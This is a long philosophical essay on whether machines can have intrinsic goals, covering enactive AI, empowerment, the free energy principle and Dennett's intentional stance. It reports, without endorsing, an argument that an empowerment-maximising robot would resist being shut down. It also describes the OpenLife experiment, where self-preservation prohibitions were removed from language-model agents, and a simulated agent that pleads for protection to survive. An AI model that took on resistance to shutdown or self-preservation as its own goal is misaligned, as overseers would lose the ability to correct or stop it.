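Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, adaptivity, teleology, agency*, argued that self-production is not enough to explain how things can have different meanings for an organism. A system either produces itself or does not. As Froese and Ziemke explain, self-production therefore yields only a crude norm, by which every event that doesn't destroy the system is equally good. An event that does destroy the system can't count as bad for it, because afterwards the system no longer exists. Yet a bacterium running short of sugar seems worse off than one with plenty, well before it starves.

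A self-producing system can survive within a certain range of states. Di Paolo calls a system adaptive if, at least in some circumstances, when it comes close enough to the edge of this range, it can distinguish changes that bring it nearer to the edge from changes that take it further away, and act on the difference to slow or reverse the dangerous ones.

Suppose that a cell dies if its energy store falls below 10 units. The store is at 30 and falling by 2 units a minute, so the cell has ten minutes left. A merely robust cell can tolerate any level above 10 but does nothing about the fall. An adaptive cell detects the fall and changes what it is doing, perhaps by swimming somewhere else, until the store falls more slowly or begins to rise. Under the definition, the store must not reach 10 while it is still falling.

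This does not require the cell to have a picture of its surroundings or to know where the edge lies. Froese and Ziemke say that it only has to monitor its own effort, because a more serious disturbance takes more work to correct. They call the resulting activity sense-making, in which a system evaluates what happens to it by how this affects its continued existence. Their two conditions contribute the following:

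| Condition | What it is necessary for | The norm it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutive autonomy | Having intrinsic goals | Uniform, since anything short of destruction is equally good |
| Adaptivity | Sense-making | Graded, since the system can be doing better or worse |

Thompson (2012) agrees that self-production isn't enough even for life, and he points to chemical systems and mathematical models that produce themselves but can't adjust flexibly to their surroundings. Paul Bourgine and John Stewart designed one such model, a hollow sphere with a membrane of molecules called C. Raw material A seeps in, and the membrane helps pairs of A molecules combine into B. When a C molecule decays, a B molecule plugs the hole it leaves and turns into C. The sphere maintains itself as long as there is enough A outside, but it can't do anything to find more if A runs short.

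Froese and Ziemke argue that constitutive autonomy and adaptivity are both necessary for agency but, unlike Barandiaran and colleagues, they don't claim that their conditions are sufficient. They expect to add more conditions as the enactive approach deals with emotions, more complicated goals and social life.

### Whether adaptivity could be enough

Building a machine that regulates itself is much easier than building one that produces itself, so roboticists would benefit if adaptivity were enough. Bourgine and Stewart proposed a similar view of cognition in 2004, calling a system cognitive if its sensations trigger actions that keep it within some limit. One of their examples is a robot that moves on a table and must neither stop nor fall off. The robot doesn't produce its own parts, so they concluded that cognition doesn't require self-production.

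Froese and Ziemke imagine adding a rule that the robot must stay on one side of the table. By Bourgine and Stewart's definition, the robot would stop being cognitive when it crossed the middle, although the limit matters only to the experimenter and not to the robot. They also object that Bourgine and Stewart count as an action any interaction that changes a system's relation to its environment, which makes it impossible to say whether the system or the environment is acting. They conclude that sense-making requires constitutive autonomy as well as adaptivity, because a system that produces its own identity provides a point of reference for its regulation.

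Their example is a little unfair, since the middle of the table is more arbitrary than its edge. A fall might smash the robot, so it preserves itself by avoiding the edge, much as a bacterium does by avoiding poison. Froese and Ziemke could reply that the robot would be just as safe if someone switched it off, whereas a bacterium can't survive for long by doing nothing. That is a real difference, but the robot also has something to lose and simply needs to do less to keep it.

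The simulated robots that Di Paolo described in 2000 are a better test because they regulate their own internal states. He used simulated evolution to select robots that approached lights and kept the firing rates of their artificial neurons within a certain range. If a neuron fired too often or too rarely, its incoming connections changed until its rate returned to that range. Di Paolo then swapped the left and right light sensors, which at first made the robots avoid the lights. This disturbed their neurons' firing rates, so the connections began to change. Some of the robots eventually approached the lights again, although they had not been selected for coping with swapped sensors.

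Froese and Ziemke regard this as a useful model of adaptivity but point out that the range of acceptable firing rates was set from outside the system. The connection between normal firing and reaching the light is also largely arbitrary, because a network might restore its firing rates without approaching the light. The connection is much closer in a bacterium, because the chemistry that does the regulating eventually stops if the bacterium fails to find food.

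### Two design principles

Froese and Ziemke turn each condition into a principle for building such systems. Their principle of constitutive autonomy requires that the system be "capable of generating its own systemic identity at some level of description". Their principle of adaptivity requires that the system actively regulate its sensorimotor interaction in relation to a viability constraint, a limit within which it must stay. They leave open where this limit comes from so that researchers can study adaptivity separately, as Di Paolo did. But a system has goals of its own only if the limit arises from its self-production.

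Froese and Ziemke call constitutive autonomy the hard problem of enactive AI, because it seems to rule out the usual ways of making a robot. An engineer who specifies the robot's structure has already given it an identity. Simulated evolution doesn't avoid this problem, since someone must first specify what will vary and compete. A designer would instead have to create conditions in which an agent forms by itself and then behaves as desired. When they wrote, nobody had produced an artificial system that met both principles.

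The closest attempts came from artificial life. Takashi Ikegami and Keisuke Suzuki simulated a cell whose membrane kept breaking and repairing itself. When there was more raw material on one side, the cell drifted towards it, because the membrane broke and repaired itself more often on the opposite side. Froese and Ziemke call this a minimal model of a system with goals of its own, since the movement results from self-production and nobody programmed it separately. But the cell didn't regulate its drifting. Froese and Ziemke also note that enactivists disagree about whether a computer simulation of an autonomous system can itself be autonomous.

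The robot EcoBot-II shows a problem with the phrase "at some level of description". Its makers designed it to run on unrefined biomass, which onboard microbes convert into electricity. Froese and Ziemke deny that the robot is constitutively autonomous, because it doesn't produce itself and the need to maintain its energy level comes from its designers. But they imagine a version that gathers enough biomass to keep going. Its foraging would feed the microbes that power the foraging, so each process would need the other. They suggest that this pattern of activity could be constitutively autonomous even though the robot is not.

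Froese and Ziemke also concede that other robots might contain similar patterns that nobody has noticed, and that researchers do not yet know how to identify an autonomous system outside chemistry. If so, Froese and Ziemke can't rule out that Parisi's robot has goals of its own. They can only say that its hunger and thirst inputs don't give it any.

*Enaction-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2014) proposes addressing these obstacles by having people interact with a machine throughout its development, so that meanings relevant to humans might develop in the machine too. The paper warns that a wide gap remains between digital systems and the continuous physical world in which metabolism arose. Children also acquire many of their goals by interacting with people, but they get hungry and tired before anyone teaches them anything. On Froese and Ziemke's view, a machine without constitutive autonomy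 would have nothing comparable to build on.

### From metabolism to meaning

In a footnote, Froese and Ziemke concede that their central claim does not follow by logical necessity. One can accept everything they say about metabolism and still deny that organisms have a meaningful perspective. They admit that they haven't explained why there is something it is like to be an organism, and they ask readers to judge the claim by how coherent a theory it makes possible.

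Froese and Ziemke make their argument more vulnerable than it needs to be by treating having a goal and having an experienced point of view as if they came together. It is fairly easy to believe that a bacterium needs sugar and acts to get it, but much harder to believe that it minds going without. Someone could accept self-maintenance as the source of intrinsic goals and leave open which organisms experience anything. The coherence of their theory also gives it only limited support, since a rival theory might be just as coherent.

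### Villalobos and Ward on purposes

Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, object even to the more modest claim about goals. They point out that nobody says a candle flame consumes wax because it is trying to preserve itself, and ask why living things should be different. They compare the enactive approach with Maturana's theory of autopoiesis, from which it developed. As they read that theory, living things are natural phenomena like any others, and natural phenomena happen without purposes, choices or norms.

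Both theories describe living things as closed networks in continual interaction with their surroundings. Villalobos and Ward argue that talk of purposes doesn't follow from this shared description. They illustrate the description with a passage from the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, in which an animal moves in response to stimuli that reach it only because its earlier movements exposed its sense organs to them. An observer can start with the stimulus or with the movement, and nothing in the loop makes either choice the correct one. Thompson accepts this and also claims that such a loop creates a self, for which the environment becomes a meaningful world. Villalobos and Ward deny that the loop justifies this further claim.

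A description of how the processes in a network depend on one another does not show that the network *ought* to continue. A flame needs oxygen to keep burning and a bacterium needs sugar to keep living, but neither fact implies that continuing is a goal.

One of Froese and Ziemke's two possible replies is to appeal to experience, as von Uexküll did. We know from our own lives that we act for purposes, and we see other animals as doing so too, so it is reasonable to think that an animal acts in a world that means something to it. This argument is plausible for dogs but much weaker for bacteria, which few people experience as purposeful before they read about them.

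The better reply is adaptivity. A bacterium changes direction when its food runs low, while a flame does nothing when its oxygen does. The bacterium's regulation also helps to produce the bacterium itself, which isn't true of a thermostat. A critic could therefore object that neither self-production nor regulation is enough on its own to give something a purpose, but the bacterium combines the two. It still exists partly because it swam towards sugar, so it seems reasonable to call finding sugar its goal, provided this doesn't also mean that it has a point of view. Villalobos and Ward themselves allow that something other than circular dynamics might justify talk of purposes.

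### The bee's sting

A worker honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal, because its barbed sting lodges in the skin and tears out of its body. If an organism's goals come from its need to keep itself going, it is hard to see how stinging could be one of them. The bee looks uncomfortably like Jonas's torpedo, which also destroys itself when it succeeds.

Insect colonies are good candidates for individuals of this kind, and the sting helps to maintain the colony. But if the colony is the individual, defending the nest is its goal, and the bee is only one of its parts. Treating the colony as the individual also doesn't help with Pacific salmon, which swim upriver, spawn and die without belonging to a colony. Reproduction could count as a kind of self-production, as in Kant's example of a tree that produces other trees of its species. But Froese and Ziemke define constitutive autonomy by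 how a single system sustains itself, and the fish that benefit are different individuals from the one that dies.

Strictly, the bee is not a counterexample to Froese and Ziemke's claim. They say that a system must maintain itself to have goals of its own, but they don't require every goal to help maintain it. A bee maintains itself for as long as it lives, so their requirement allows it to have goals that don't help it survive, as people do when they go on hunger strike.

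This reply saves the claim but leaves the bee's goal unexplained. If stinging doesn't serve the bee's self-maintenance, something else must make it the bee's own goal, and the two conditions don't specify what. One could answer that the bee evolved to sting, but if evolution can give a bee a goal of its own, Froese and Ziemke need another reason to deny that simulated evolution can give one to a robot.

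### Goals from selection and learning

The philosopher Ruth Millikan is the best-known defender of the view that functions come from selection. On this view, hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood helped earlier hearts to be copied. Likewise, a worker bee's sting has a function, even if using it kills the bee, because stinging protected the colony in the past and so helped the workers' relatives to reproduce.

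In an appendix, Froese and Ziemke object that an evolutionary history doesn't explain what makes a goal the agent's own. In their view, an evolutionary algorithm imposes goals from outside, as a designer does. They also borrow Jonas's argument that explaining goals by evolutionary history is self-defeating. If all our reasons reduce to facts about history, we never act for genuine reasons, so we could not rationally accept the theory.

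The argument from Jonas is unconvincing. Explaining how people became able to reason doesn't show that they can't reason, just as explaining how eyes evolved doesn't show that nobody sees. Froese and Ziemke also group Millikan with biologists who treat purposes as a convenient shorthand, but she thinks functions are real and that history determines what they are.

Froese and Ziemke have a stronger case when they say that their definition applies to a system as it is now, whatever its past. Suppose some molecules came together by chance to form an exact copy of a living bacterium. It would swim towards sugar and starve without it, like any other bacterium. A strict selection account implies that none of its parts would have a function, because it has no ancestors, whereas Froese and Ziemke's account implies that it would have goals from the start. Their account seems better in this case, although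 the bee's sting favours the selection account.

A system that learns has a history of its own, and the philosopher Patrick Butlin gives learning an important role in agency. In reinforcement learning, a system becomes more likely to repeat behaviour that led to reward. A program that has learned chess this way makes certain moves because similar moves helped it win earlier games. The results of its past behaviour have shaped what it does, which isn't true of a thermostat.

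Froese and Ziemke's objection to value systems applies here too, because a programmer chose to reward winning. If the programmer had rewarded losing, the program would have learned to lose just as thoroughly and been no worse off. Defenders of learning can reply that animals didn't choose what they find rewarding either, since evolution largely settled it. But an animal that found starvation rewarding would soon die. So learning can explain how a system comes to pursue a particular goal, but explaining why success matters to the system seems to also require something like self-maintenance.

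### Froese's later view

Froese later put more weight on death, though his view remained recognisably Jonas's. In *Life is Precious Because it is Precarious* (2017), he traces meaning to the possibility of death. An organism is irreplaceable and must keep securing what it needs to exist, so its life matters to it. When it adapts instead of disintegrating, it expresses a value that is part of its way of life.

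Froese revised this account two years later with the philosopher Shigeru Taguchi. In *The Problem of Meaning in AI and Robotics* (2019), they still hold that things are meaningful for living beings because those beings are precarious, adaptive and self-producing, but they no longer think this is enough. If chemistry completely determines each turn a bacterium makes on its way to sugar, we can explain its whole path without mentioning that sugar is good for it. The meaning of the sugar then appears to make no difference to what happens.

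Froese and Taguchi distinguish three ways of fitting meaning into nature, labelled like programming code. "Nature++" adds something, usually mental representations, between an organism and its environment. "Nature==" identifies the mind with the dynamics of brain, body and world, as enactivists tend to do. They prefer "nature--", which takes something away. They propose that physical nature is incomplete and not fully deterministic, which allows intentions to affect what happens. They suggest that the mathematics of quantum physics might help describe this indeterminacy in living things.

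In the published referees' reports on *The Problem of Meaning in AI and Robotics*, one referee doubted that indeterminacy was either sufficient or necessary. The referee could imagine a machine that used a quantum model to make decisions without grasping what it was doing, and a person who could not have acted otherwise but knew why she acted. Froese and Taguchi agree that indeterminacy isn't sufficient. They say their account allows that an intention could in principle affect a movement, but doesn't explain how.

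The referee seems right that indeterminacy isn't necessary. A coin rolls because it is round, even if the positions and forces of its atoms determine everything it does. Similarly, a bacterium may turn because its food is running out, even if chemistry determines every turn. Indeterminacy also does little to show that a goal is the system's own, since a random event inside a bacterium is no more the bacterium's doing than a determined one.

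Froese has since developed the idea under the name irruption theory. It holds that the more an agent's motives contribute to its behaviour, the less its earlier physical states determine that behaviour. If so, experimenters should find that motivated behaviour is less predictable from the underlying physical processes. They would still have to distinguish this effect from ordinary noise, such as that from a loose wire in a robot, which also makes behaviour harder to predict.

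## Empowerment and free energy as sources of a machine's own goals

Froese and Ziemke's requirement describes what a machine with its own goals would have to be like, but not what to program into it. Any task the designer writes in is an extrinsic goal, but with nothing written in, the machine has no reason to do one thing rather than another. Some researchers have tried to solve this problem with a quantity that is defined without reference to any task and that a machine could calculate from its own sensors and movements. The two main candidates are empowerment, which measures how much a system can do, and free energy, which measures how far a system is from the conditions it expects to be in.

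### Measuring a robot's options

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. According to *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), part of the idea was to find something common to drives as different as making money, leading a gang and keeping one's blood sugar steady, all of which leave a person able to do more. In *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, Guckelsberger and Salge propose empowerment as the value function that Froese and Ziemke's machine needs.

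Empowerment is the greatest amount of information that a system's actions can carry into its later sensor states:

E(s) = max I(S′; A) = max [H(S′) − H(S′ | A)]

Here s is the present state, A is the action and S′ is the next sensor state. H(S′) is the uncertainty about what the sensors will register next, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. The difference, I(S′; A), is the information, in bits, that the action carries about the next sensor state. The maximum is over all probability distributions on the available actions.

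*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates the idea with a grid and the moves up, down, left and right. Suppose a robot on such a grid has a sensor that registers which square it is in, and a move into a wall leaves it in place.

| Situation | Possible outcomes of one move | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Open floor | Four neighbouring squares | log₂ 4 = 2 bits |
| Corner | Two neighbouring squares, or staying put | log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits |
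| Broken robot | Staying put | log₂ 1 = 0 bits |

If the robot in the corner chose all four moves equally often, it would stay put half the time and its moves would carry only 1.5 bits. To reach 1.58 bits, it has to choose each blocked move half as often as each open one, which makes the three outcomes equally likely. Empowerment measures what the robot could do, so the robot doesn't have to choose its moves this way in practice. A robot that maximises empowerment heads for places where the figure is high.

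A robot can have many possible outcomes and still have zero empowerment. On a floor so slippery that every command sends it to a random neighbouring square, H(S′) and H(S′ | A) are both 2 bits, so empowerment is zero. It is also zero if the wheels work perfectly but the sensor is stuck. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* compares such states to the psychologist Martin Seligman's "learned helplessness", in which people find that their actions have random effects or none.

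Designers can also measure empowerment over sequences of moves, as *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) defines it. With two moves, the robot can reach nine squares from the open floor (3.17 bits) but only six from the corner (2.58 bits). *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) points out that if nothing happens by chance, maximising empowerment leads the robot to the state from which it can reach the most states in the allotted number of moves.

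A thermostat has some empowerment too. It can open or close its contact, and given enough time this may determine whether its sensor registers a cold room or a warm one, which gives it up to one bit of empowerment. If the windows are open in January, the room stays cold either way and the thermostat's empowerment falls to zero. This does not harm the thermostat, so a quantity can track a system's options without mattering to the system.

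### From keeping options open to staying in existence

Guckelsberger and Salge consider systems that need energy and materials from outside. Such a system must be able to affect its surroundings and register the results. If its empowerment falls to zero, it can do neither, so it will eventually fall apart unless someone helps it. They therefore treat zero empowerment as the limit of viability and define death as losing the ability to recover without help.

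Guckelsberger and Salge think maintaining empowerment works better than monitoring a single variable such as battery charge. Switching off a robot reduces its empowerment to zero even if its battery is full. They infer that a robot built to maintain its empowerment "would try to hinder an external force from shutting it down". The designer doesn't have to write a rule against being switched off or specify which states count as death. They cite a 2014 simulation by Guckelsberger and Polani in which agents that maximised empowerment sustained themselves even when energy was very scarce.

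Empowerment is also supposed to provide adaptivity. Guckelsberger and Salge imagine an agent crossing a narrow bridge in a strong wind. The agent can't be partly damaged. It stays intact unless it is blown off, and then it can no longer act. A gust is more likely to blow it off near the edge, so its expected options are fewer there than in the middle. It can therefore rank its positions as better or worse without first getting hurt. They conclude that a system can make sense of its surroundings even without the range of survivable states that Di Paolo's definition of adaptivity assumes.

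Guckelsberger and Salge's argument for constitutive autonomy is weaker. A system that maintains its empowerment also preserves its capacity to maintain it, and they compare this to autopoiesis, in which an organisation keeps itself constant. But a robot could keep its 2 bits of empowerment for years by avoiding corners, without any of its parts producing or repairing another. A bacterium that stays able to act usually also produces itself, which is perhaps why the two look alike. Guckelsberger and Salge also admit that they assume an established boundary between agent and world, since one can calculate empowerment for any boundary. So empowerment presupposes an individual, as actions and norms do for Barandiaran and colleagues.

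Equating zero empowerment with death also depends on how far ahead one looks. A patient under general anaesthetic can't affect anything she will perceive in the next ten seconds, but she will have plenty of options by the evening. Some goals also use up options. A honeybee that stings a mammal gives up all its future options, and a person who takes a vow gives up some. Empowerment might be one of a creature's goals, or a useful default when it has nothing more specific to do, which is how Guckelsberger and Salge describe the original hypothesis, but it is less plausible as the source of all the creature's goals.

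### The designer's choice of quantity

Guckelsberger and Salge say that maximising empowerment doesn't make a system's existence precarious. Precariousness must come from how the system depends on its surroundings, or from a designer who specifies it, and most robots lack it. They argue that empowerment becomes tied to a machine's own identity only if the machine would otherwise break down.

An obvious objection is that somebody still chose to have the machine maximise empowerment. In *Addressing the “Why?” in Computational Creativity*, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton show how damaging this kind of objection can be. They imagine questioning The Painting Fool, Colton's portrait-painting program, and getting truthful answers, and every line of questioning leads back to the programmer. The program painted a portrait in a certain way because a newspaper article had set its simulated mood. It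 was reading the newspaper because its programmer told it to, and the programmer wanted it to have an interesting backstory so that it would appear more creative.

Guckelsberger and colleagues don't think a general-purpose motivation is enough to give a machine goals of its own. In a project called Curious Whispers, small robots listen to one another's tunes and prefer those neither too familiar nor too strange. If they hear nothing interesting, they make up their own. This counts as intrinsic motivation in the technical sense, since it depends only on the robots' own experience. But Guckelsberger and colleagues can't see what a moderately novel tune has to do with a robot's survival, so they doubt that the curiosity is the robot's own.

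Guckelsberger and Salge concede that empowerment doesn't truly emerge from the system, and claim only that it is "sufficiently intrinsic". It depends on the local relation between the machine's actions and its sensors, and nobody has to specify what a sensor reading means. This answers one of Froese and Ziemke's complaints, that only an observer can interpret hunger inputs. Their complaint about value systems still applies, because a programmer could change "maximise" to "minimise", and an ordinary robot would then drive into the nearest corner and stay there undamaged.

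If the machine had to forage to hold together, the change would destroy it. That is probably the best answer to the objection, but it means that the machine's goals are its own mainly because its existence is precarious, and empowerment is one of several things that such a machine might usefully track.

### Markov blankets and expected states

Froese returned to the problem with two philosophers who favour a different quantity, free energy. In *The Problem of Meaning*, Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) ask whether the free energy principle, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, can describe an agent with goals of its own. They don't expect engineers to build a metabolism soon, so they aim for self-sustaining habits, like those in Egbert and Barandiaran's model.

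The principle needs a boundary, and it takes one from statistics. In a network of variables, the Markov blanket of a variable is the set of neighbours that screens it off from everything else. Anyone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the variable from the rest of the network. Friston applies this to whole systems. A submarine gives a rough picture:

- external states: the sea and the rocks;
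- sensory states: the readings of the sonar and the depth gauge;
- internal states: what is going on among the crew;
- active states: the angle of the rudder and the speed of the propeller.

The sensory and active states together form the blanket. If the crew have no other contact with the sea, then someone who knows the readings and the rudder angle can't predict the crew's behaviour any better by also finding out where the rocks are. In symbols, with μ for internal, η for external and b for blanket states:

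p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) × p(η | b)

This is offered as a criterion of individuality because the equation separates an inside from an outside without reference to anyone's purposes. Perception corresponds to the outside influencing the inside through the sensory states, and action to the inside influencing the outside through the active states.

Goals come from the states that a system expects to be in. "Expects" has a technical meaning here. A living thing stays within a limited set of states, such as a certain range of body temperature or, for a fish, being in water. States in this set are probable for that kind of creature, and states outside it are improbable, or "surprising". A creature can't calculate surprise directly, because it would have to consider every possible cause of what it senses. It can, however, keep down its free energy, which is never less than the surprise:

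F = −log p(s) + D

The first term is the surprise of the sensory state s. D measures how far the system's internal states are from the best possible inference about what caused s, and it can't be negative. Suppose s has a probability of 1/8, which is a surprise of 3 bits, and D is 2 bits, so F is 5 bits. Better inference can lower F to 3 bits, but the system has to act to lower it further. If it brings about a sensory state with a probability of 1/2, F can fall to 1 bit. Eating when hungry is such an action, because it returns blood sugar to the level the organism expects.

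### Pendulums and a simulated bacterium

Taken broadly, the free energy principle covers far too much. Kiverstein and colleagues accept that it applies to pebbles and to two pendulums hanging from one beam. Each pendulum affects the other by shaking the beam, until they swing in time. One can describe each as inferring the other's motion, but Kiverstein and colleagues call this "mere" active inference and say it is only a description.

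Some free energy theorists reserve agency for systems that choose among sequences of actions by comparing the free energy they expect from each. Such a system balances reaching the states it prefers against reducing its uncertainty about its surroundings. The second aim is needed because a creature that only avoided surprise might do best by staying in a dark, quiet room. A system that explores accepts more uncertainty for a while in order to have less later.

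Kiverstein and colleagues use the example of a simulated bacterium from a 2020 paper by Alexander Tschantz and colleagues. It could run straight ahead or tumble into a new direction. It preferred rising concentrations of food and tumbled when it expected a worse result from running on. At first it also tumbled to learn what tumbling did, until there was little left to learn. The simulated agents managed at least some chemotaxis. Kiverstein and colleagues count this as a minimal form of adaptivity, because changes in free energy indicate how well the agent is doing and alter what it does next.

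But the preference for food was part of the agent's model, and the agent had no body to consume it. Kiverstein and colleagues raise this difficulty themselves. A model of autonomy need not be autonomous, just as a model of a storm isn't wet, and their agent exchanges no matter or energy with anything to produce itself. They also say that in most models of this type, the modeller specifies in advance which courses of action the agent may consider. An agent may also expect something it doesn't want. Someone who has been ill for years may expect, with good reason, to be in pain tomorrow. A defender of the theory can answer that her organism still "expects" health in the technical sense, but somebody then has to determine which states count as expected, and for a simulated agent that is the programmer.

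### Whether the blanket belongs to the system

Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues argue in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* that a Markov blanket found in a model need not be a boundary in the world. Markov blankets began as a feature of statistical models, in which someone chooses the variables, draws the network and then finds a blanket in it. A different choice of variables may put the blanket somewhere else. If so, it is no more objective than the thermostat's boundary, which depends on the engineer's purpose.

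Kathryn Nave objects that an organism constantly replaces its material, so one must know how it is organised before choosing the model's variables. Vicente Raja and colleagues add that a cell makes its membrane, whereas a system's internal states don't make its Markov blanket. Kiverstein and colleagues reply that each process within an organism can have its own blanket. Process A enables process B when A's active states keep B's sensory states within the range that B needs, and if B does the same for A, the two sustain each other. This shows how to describe a self-sustaining network in terms of blankets, but it doesn't answer Nave, because one still has to identify the processes first, and it is their mutual dependence that makes them an individual, as in the 2009 definition.

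Raja and colleagues also argued that some interesting systems have no Markov blanket, so the free energy principle can't apply to them. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) disputes the premise, citing a result that the probability of finding a "soft" blanket, which lets a little influence through, between parts of a system approaches 1 as the number of variables grows. This reply defends the principle but weakens the case for using blankets as a criterion of individuality, because if nearly every large system contains them, finding one does little to show where an individual ends.

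Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, criticise the mathematics. They found that published definitions of the blanket were not equivalent, and that steps in Friston's 2013 argument from blankets to inference needed unstated assumptions. Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) replied in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* that all of the observations were interesting, and that "some are correct and none confound" the principle. They treat the 2013 paper as an early formulation and discuss which couplings between states a blanket allows.

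Miguel Aguilera and others studied simple linear systems and found that the equations hold only if the influences between system and environment are fully symmetrical. But an agent is supposed to modulate its coupling with the world in a way that the world doesn't reciprocate, so the mathematics would exclude exactly the systems it was meant to describe. Kiverstein and colleagues answer that the blanket is an idealisation, which real systems violate for short periods but conform to on average. A blanket that held strictly at every moment would rule out memory. If the submarine's crew remember a rock that the sonar detected an hour ago, their behaviour is related to the rock even though the present readings are not, so the present blanket no longer screens them off from it.

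Kiverstein and colleagues reject the view that Markov blankets are merely convenient, and they think such models can be approximately true of real organisation. That is a reasonable defence, since a model can be accurate without including every detail. But if the blanket approximates an organism's boundary, something other than the blanket must determine where that boundary is. The best candidate they offer is the self-sustaining network that they took from the enactive approach.

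Di Paolo, Thompson and Randall Beer object that organisms don't keep returning to a fixed set of states, since a caterpillar becomes a butterfly and people acquire skills that change what they can do. Kiverstein and colleagues suggest that systems which balance exploring with reaching preferred states will move among patterns without settling into any, so their history will continue to affect what they do. As far as they knew, nobody had yet built a model of such a system.

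### Machines that can run down

Neither proposal supplies precariousness, but several recent projects try to add it. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) rewards simulated agents for bringing internal variables closer to set points. It also adds "vulnerability", meaning that the worse an agent's internal state is, the harder it is for the agent to regulate. This reproduces one feature of living things, such as a starving animal that becomes worse at hunting, that a battery gauge lacks.

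*Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (Chen and Chen, 2026) describes a simulated agent that can prolong its life by persuading others to protect it. The agent starts with 350 units of health and can never regain any. In each encounter a partner asks it a question, after which ageing takes about 4 units unless the partner agrees to protect it. Damage increases as health falls, up to double, so an agent that always stayed silent would last about 60 encounters. Instead of staying silent, the agent can plead for protection without answering, which uses 0.25 units, or answer and ask for protection, which uses 1.75. At full health, pleading saves more health than it uses, on average, if it works more than about one time in sixteen. Answering as well saves more than pleading alone only if it raises the chance of protection by more than about 38 percentage points.

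The agent learned how different partners responded to different ways of speaking, and it chose by estimating how much life each option would leave it. Its choices depended on both its health and its history. When Chen and Chen reset the body after each encounter, the agent's words still influenced its partners but no longer affected how long it would last. Chen and Chen also distinguish it from an earlier simulated robot with variables for hunger and thirst, which carried on working when they ran out, whereas their agent ends when its health reaches zero. However, a rule in the program ends it, and its efforts can only slow a decline that Chen and Chen wrote in, not maintain it in the way that eating maintains a bacterium.

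*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) moved the problem out of simulation by giving programs a real budget. Six agents based on language models ran for about twelve weeks with internet access, persistent memory and a way to receive payment. Every call to a model cost money, and the experiment counted an agent as dead when its balance reached zero. At first, one agent spent most of its daily budget waking every five minutes, finding nothing to do and going back to sleep.

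None of the agents earned enough to keep going on the initial balance of $600, so Masumori and colleagues introduced a basic income of $15 a day. On day 85 a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays that one agent had compiled and put on sale, the first money any of them had earned unprompted. The researchers blame the low earnings on the agents' architecture and an internet that shuts out non-human users. They also observe that a language model good at solving the problems people give it is much worse at finding the problems it must solve to persist.

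The agents became more active without being asked, but mainly after Masumori and colleagues changed their instructions. The original prompt told the agents to have no independent goals and not to pursue self-preservation. The researchers removed those instructions and told the agents that they were artificial life. The researchers acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate behaviour that emerged by itself from the effect of the new instructions.

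An agent's memory files also stay intact when its bill goes unpaid, so anyone who tops up the account can restart the agent, just as anyone can recharge a robot with a flat battery.

Physical robots have limits of their own. Four-legged robots often stop because a few joint motors overheat long before the battery is empty. Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026), in *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, trained a robot to walk with a gait that reduces heat and spreads it across the motors. Carrying 5 kg at 1 metre per second, it walked for 174 minutes until its battery ran down, with its hottest motor still 14 °C below the shutdown threshold. A robot with an ordinary learned gait overheated after 19 minutes.

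So how long this robot can keep working depends on how it moves. But it has no temperature input, and its gait comes from a reward that Ségas and colleagues designed, so it can't detect that it is approaching the limit and change its behavior, as Di Paolo's adaptivity requires. It would stay coolest by standing still, and it has to walk only because people want it to.

Engineers may not need to settle whether a machine that regulates its internal states is autonomous in the philosophical sense. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026), a review of such machines, argues that this regulation can make robots more robust either way. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets a stricter test, requiring that a system's sense of success and failure be grounded in its own activity. To pass it, a machine would probably have to obtain and replace the parts it is made of. In *Robot Metabolism*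 (2024), Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues have started on the material side of that problem with machines meant to grow by consuming other machines.

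## Agency as relative to an observer or a frame of reference

Some philosophers and computer scientists doubt that there is a fact about whether a system has goals of its own, though anyone trying to build such a system assumes there is. They think whether something has goals, acts, or even forms a single system depends partly on who is describing it and why. Russell and Norvig's phrase "can be viewed as" is compatible with this position but isn't an argument for it. The best-known argument comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

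### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, one uses the laws of physics and the thing's make-up. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as its designer intended, as people do when they set an alarm clock without knowing what is inside it. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and expects it to act accordingly. For Dennett, a system has beliefs and goals if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably. Hardly anyone could predict a chess program's next move from its electronics, but assuming that it wants to win helps a good deal.

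Dennett's *True Believers* contrasts two views of belief. Realists think asking whether someone has a certain belief is like asking whether she has a certain virus, while interpretationists think it is more like asking whether she has style or talent. Dennett wants to keep something of both views. He imagines a Martian who can calculate the path of every particle, and an Earthling who overhears a woman on the phone to her husband, who is bringing his boss home for dinner. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon stop outside with two people in it. The Martian can predict this too, but only by an enormous calculation, and can't understand how the Earthling did it.

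In a passage reprinted in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, Dennett says the Earthling succeeds at predicting because patterns in human affairs hold despite physical variations. If the usual road is closed, the husband takes another one and the prediction still comes true. Dennett's relativism is fairly mild because the pattern exists whether or not anyone notices it, although an observer who doesn't think in terms of beliefs and desires will miss it.

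Dennett allows the intentional stance even towards a thermostat. Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a restriction called the unity condition. A hungry animal may dig, climb or give chase, depending on what it senses, and no single chemical explanation covers just these cases. They belong together because the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide some. In a thermostat, one mechanism explains every closing of the switch, so mentioning a goal adds nothing. The restriction is sensible because it ties goals to how varied a system's behaviour is, not just to an observer's convenience.

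### Scoring agents against devices

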